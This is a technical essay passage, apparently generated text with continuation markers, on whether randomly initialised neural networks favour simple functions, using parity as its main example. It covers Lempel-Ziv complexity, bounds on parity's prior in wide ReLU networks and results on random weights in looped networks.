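The table of the last input has three words, because everything after the second bit repeats. The table of full parity has 13. To get the complexity, we average the word counts of the string and its reversal and multiply by log₂ 128 = 7. The reversals have the same counts, so the complexity is 21 for the last input and 91 for full parity. A random table has about 22 words and a complexity of roughly 150.

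So at seven inputs, the measure puts parity closer to a random function than to a single input, partly because the table is short. For every d from 2 to 7, the table of full parity has exactly 2d − 1 words. If this pattern continues, parity on 20 bits has 39 words, while a random table of that length has more than 50,000.

The measure also depends on the order of the inputs, although the prior does not. The function that returns the next-to-last input has the table 0011 0011 …, with four words and a complexity of 28, compared with 21 for the function that returns the last input. A fully connected network with independent random weights treats all inputs alike, so it computes the two functions equally often.

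Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the prior also correlates with other measures, including sensitivity, which is how often the output changes when one input flips. Parity has a very short program, but every flip changes its output, so its sensitivity is as high as possible. The supplement cites evidence that random networks are more likely to compute functions with low sensitivity.

### The prior of parity in a wide network

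The main text of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* gives no measured prior for parity, but we can calculate an upper bound for a two-layer ReLU network with seven inputs of +1 or −1. The network's input weights and biases are drawn from one Gaussian distribution and its output weights from another. Its output is a sum of independent contributions, which become smaller and more numerous as hidden units are added. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, the output's values on the 128 input strings therefore follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

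We can write the output as a weighted sum of the 128 parities of subsets of the inputs, counting the constant as the parity of no inputs. Reversing the sign of all the weights on one input leaves their distribution unchanged, but it reverses the coefficient of every parity that includes that input. No two coefficients can therefore be correlated, and Gaussian quantities without correlation are independent. If the output has a variance of 1, the coefficients have these standard deviations:

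| Inputs in the parity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.073 | 0.012 | 0.0067 | 0.0052 |

To compute full parity, the network's output must have the right sign on every string. The coefficient of full parity then equals the average absolute value of the output, and no coefficient can be larger than that average. So the coefficient of full parity must be at least as large as each of the other 127, although it is typically 50 times smaller than the coefficient of a single input. Applying this condition to just the constant and the seven single inputs is enough to show that the prior probability of parity is below 10⁻¹³. A sample of 10¹⁰ networks would almost certainly not include one that computes parity.

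The full condition is much stricter, because all 128 outputs must have the right sign. The prior is the integral of the Gaussian density over all such outputs. Setting every coefficient except that of full parity to zero in the exponent can only increase the density, and the integral then has an exact value. With s for a standard deviation and s₇ for that of full parity,

prior ≤ ½ · π^(−64) · 128^64 · (63!/127!) · (product of s₇/s over the other 127 coefficients) < 10⁻⁹⁰.

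The average prior of all 2¹²⁸ functions is 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Parity's prior is therefore smaller than the average by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. If the prior were 2^(−K̃), parity, with a complexity of 91, would have a prior of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸. Even the infinitely deep chaotic network, which has no preference for simple functions, gives parity a higher prior than this two-layer network does.

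The calculation applies to infinitely wide networks. At probabilities this small, a network of ordinary width could behave quite differently, because a few of its units might happen to form something close to the zigzag.

The low prior does not come from the size of the weights. If each input weight and bias is +1 or −1 at random, the typical norm is the same as for Gaussian weights of variance 1, but the standard deviation of full parity's coefficient rises from 0.0052 to 0.078. Abbe and colleagues found that the same change of starting weights made full parity learnable by gradient descent.

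An estimate of the standard deviations suggests that, for large d, full parity has a below-average prior probability in wide networks with Gaussian weights, even though its minimum norm is one of the lower ones. Its R-norm is at most about 5d, while the R-norm of nearly every function grows exponentially with d.

### Why the bound works in only one direction

These results are compatible with the upper bound on the prior, because that bound says only that probable functions are simple. Its proof turns a high prior into a short program. Suppose that the weights have finite precision, so that a program can calculate the prior of every function. An efficient code gives short code words to probable functions, and a function with prior P gets one of about log₂(1/P) bits. A program can contain this code word together with a description of the network, and use them to recover the function. Its length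 is log₂(1/P) plus a constant, so

K ≤ log₂(1/P) + constant, or P ≤ 2^(−K + constant).

If P is tiny, the code word is long, but the function may have a much shorter program unrelated to the network. The perceptron is an extreme case because it cannot compute two-bit parity, so this function has a prior of zero despite its one-line program. The bound would hold even for a network that could compute only constants.

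Valle Pérez and colleagues mention a statistical result in the other direction, that functions found by random sampling usually have a prior close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale. This result does not cover functions that sampling practically never finds. Mingard and colleagues add that the bound shows that any strong bias must favour simple functions, but does not explain why networks have a bias. They also point out that the rigorous proof applies only to true program length, and only when that length is large enough, so the success of Lempel-Ziv estimates on small systems still lacks a full explanation.

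*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* uses the parity of the black pixels in an image as an example of a function with a short program, and contrasts it with a random function that needs a large lookup table. The example is correct about program length but is a poor guide to what random networks compute.

An informal argument for the missing direction is that a function taking up only a small part of weight space must be complex, because specifying it requires nearly all the weights. Critics object that a function can be hard to specify through weights but easy to specify in another way, such as by a program that repeats one operation many times.

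Some defenders of the simplicity account accept this objection and offer their own counterexample, the function that copies a string of bits to the output. It has a very short program, but a fully connected network trained only on odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, and nothing in the network's structure makes it treat that position like the others. These defenders maintain that the bias is still informative, because several measures of complexity correlate with the prior. That is a reasonable defence of the general trend, but the measures disagree about parity.

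### Random weights in looped networks

In looped networks with fixed precision, the minimum norm follows program length. Musat also asks whether random weights favour short programs in these networks, and his answer is partly negative.

Let the network grow, draw all its weights independently from the same distribution, and let μ be the limit of the expected number of non-zero weights. Musat's Proposition 14 covers two cases:

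- **μ is infinite.** The probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed limit tends to zero.
- **μ is finite.** The probability of drawing a network that ever produces output, on any input, tends to zero.

The infinite case follows because every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm. If the expected number of non-zero weights is 1,000, the chance of drawing fewer than 500 is at most 0.4 per cent.

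When μ, the average number of non-zero weights, is finite, those weights are too scattered to work together. To produce output or stop, a network needs some unit with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight to the part that controls output or stopping. In a network with D weights, the chance of this is at most 2μ²/D. With an average of 250 non-zero weights among a billion, about as many as the looped network for parity needs, the chance is at most one in 8,000. The parity network has a low norm, but nearly all networks with that many randomly placed weights never produce output or stop.

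Giving each function a probability that depends only on its minimum norm does not solve the problem either. Musat considers probabilities proportional to β^(−norm) for a fixed β. With ternary weights, N non-zero weights can store about N log₂ N bits, so the number of functions with a norm of about N grows roughly as N^N. N^N eventually outgrows β^N for any β, so the probabilities add up to infinity. The corresponding sum for programs, with probabilities of 2^(−K), stays finite if no program is the beginning of another.

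The proposition doesn't establish what networks with many non-zero weights compute. A network with a large norm can compute a function whose minimum norm is small, because most of its weights may be redundant. Random weights could therefore favour short programs even if they almost never produce a low-norm network. Musat leaves open whether they do, and what happens when the size of the network is also random.
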